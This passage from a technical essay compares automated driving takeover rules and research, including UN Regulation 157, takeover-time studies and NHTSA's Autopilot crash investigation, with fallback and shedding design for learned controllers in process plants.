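2. If the driver doesn't respond, the car escalates the request within four seconds.
3. If there is still no response, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over.

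After a severe failure, the car can start the manoeuvre immediately. It must also be able to brake for an imminent collision while it waits for the driver.

For planned events, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres during a ten-second wait for the driver and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The request therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway. This is the same kind of time budget as the reactor's, but calculated for a human who never responds.

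The manoeuvre is closer to a plant trip than to a fallback, since it ends the journey. It may also depend on some of the same sensors and computers as normal automated driving, so it may not be as independent as a PID loop running in its own device.

### Touching the wheel is not the same as being in control

Takeover time usually means the time from the request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first deliberate action. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing a visual task, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

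That last result is a good reason to hold regular fallback drills. It also means that drivers in experiments with repeated takeovers may respond faster than they would after months without one.

The average is a poor design limit because some people take far longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were only monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they were reading, but individual times ranged from roughly 2 to 26 seconds. Some drivers would have exceeded the UN regulation's ten seconds, although there was no emergency to make them hurry.

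People can respond quickly to a takeover warning and still respond badly. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared warnings given five and seven seconds before a hazard. With the shorter warning, drivers reacted sooner but generally drove worse.

In *Transition to manual*, another simulator study, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after taking over. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds. The times for touching the wheel and for stabilizing the steering come from different experiments, but they suggest that regaining good control can take more than ten times as long as touching the wheel.

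Most of this work used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants know that something is likely to happen. The exact times probably don't transfer to real roads, let alone to control rooms, but the finding that stable control lags behind the first action is more likely to. A plant that times its operators should therefore measure until the level or temperature is steady again, not until someone first moves a valve.

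### Disengaging a second before the crash

In 2022, the US road safety regulator NHTSA expanded its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The agency examined 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for about eight seconds on average.

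An average takeover takes 2.7 seconds, so a handback less than one second before impact leaves the driver too little time. But the disengagement probably didn't cause these crashes. The failure came earlier, when the system kept driving towards the obstacle and the driver didn't intervene. The timing alone doesn't show that Tesla switched the system off to avoid blame, as some people suggested, because a system may also disengage when it detects an imminent collision or when the driver finally brakes.

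The counting rule matters because many of these crashes would not count against Autopilot if it had to be active at the moment of impact. NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers crashes in which driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Tesla's safety statistics have used a five-second window.

A plant's shed log needs a similar rule, but with a much longer window. When the learned controller left the buffer tank filling at 2 cubic metres an hour, the tank overflowed 90 minutes after the shed. With a 30-second window, the overflow would count against the base layer. The window has to be at least as long as the plant takes to show the effects of the learned controller's last commands, which could be several hours.

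### How far the comparison with a plant holds

The main differences are in who takes over and how soon they have to act:

| System | Who or what takes over | Time before someone must act | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner autopilot | A pilot | Seconds | The aircraft may leave its flight path |
| Driver assistance | A driver who should already be watching | Sometimes under a second | The car may crash |
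| UN Regulation 157 | A driver who may be looking elsewhere | Usually ten seconds or more | The car slows to a stop |
| Plant with a sound base layer | PID loops | Often minutes or hours | The loops hold their setpoints |

There is a fairly strong case against applying the aviation evidence to the last row, because working PID loops take over by themselves. The aviation rule requires an alarm at every disconnect, which would be a mistake for such a plant.

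The comparison is much closer for plants where people take over. At the Yokkaichi distillation column, stopping the learned controller means operators have to adjust two valves by hand. At the air separation plant in Nanjing, operators had to correct the oxygen output by hand. These operators had more time than a pilot, but they also had to work out a correction that the automation had been making for them. Plants like these should allow for slow responses from some operators and have an automatic holding state for when nobody responds.

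"Bark before bite" is useful even with a good base layer. Suppose the steam supply to the heated tank weakens, and the learned controller keeps the tank at 60 °C by cutting the cold feed by 20 points and opening the steam valve to 90%. The temperature does not reveal the problem. A shed then restores the normal feed, which needs 20 more points of steam, but only 10 are left. The tank cools towards 50 °C, even though every loop is in the right mode and the transfer was bumpless.

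A temperature alarm can't give advance warning of this, because the temperature is normal until the shed. The DCS could instead regularly calculate whether the fallback settings would leave enough valve travel, and alert the operator when they wouldn't. The operator could then reduce production or fix the steam supply while the learned controller is still controlling the tank's temperature. If the learned controller is at fault, it has to be shed immediately, but otherwise an immediate shed would only cause the upset sooner.

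Plants could also adopt the two limits on transients. The 0.5-point limit on the steam cascade makes sense for a planned shed in steady conditions, but it may be impossible to meet after a sensor failure or during an upset. A loop that takes over from a bad command may need to make a large correction. A separate limit for abnormal conditions could allow that correction, as long as the plant stays within all its limits and an ordinary operator could manage any remaining work.

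Plant operators can also end up working against a controller, as the pilots in those accidents worked against the autopilot. An operator who distrusts a learned controller might trim a valve or a lower-level setpoint by hand while the controller is still active. The controller then corrects harder in the opposite direction, and its correction remains when either the operator or the controller stops. A clear manual intervention should therefore shed the affected group of loops, or the DCS should refuse it and tell the operator to switch the controller off first. As with the 25-pound push, the threshold should be high enough that an accidental touch doesn't trigger it.
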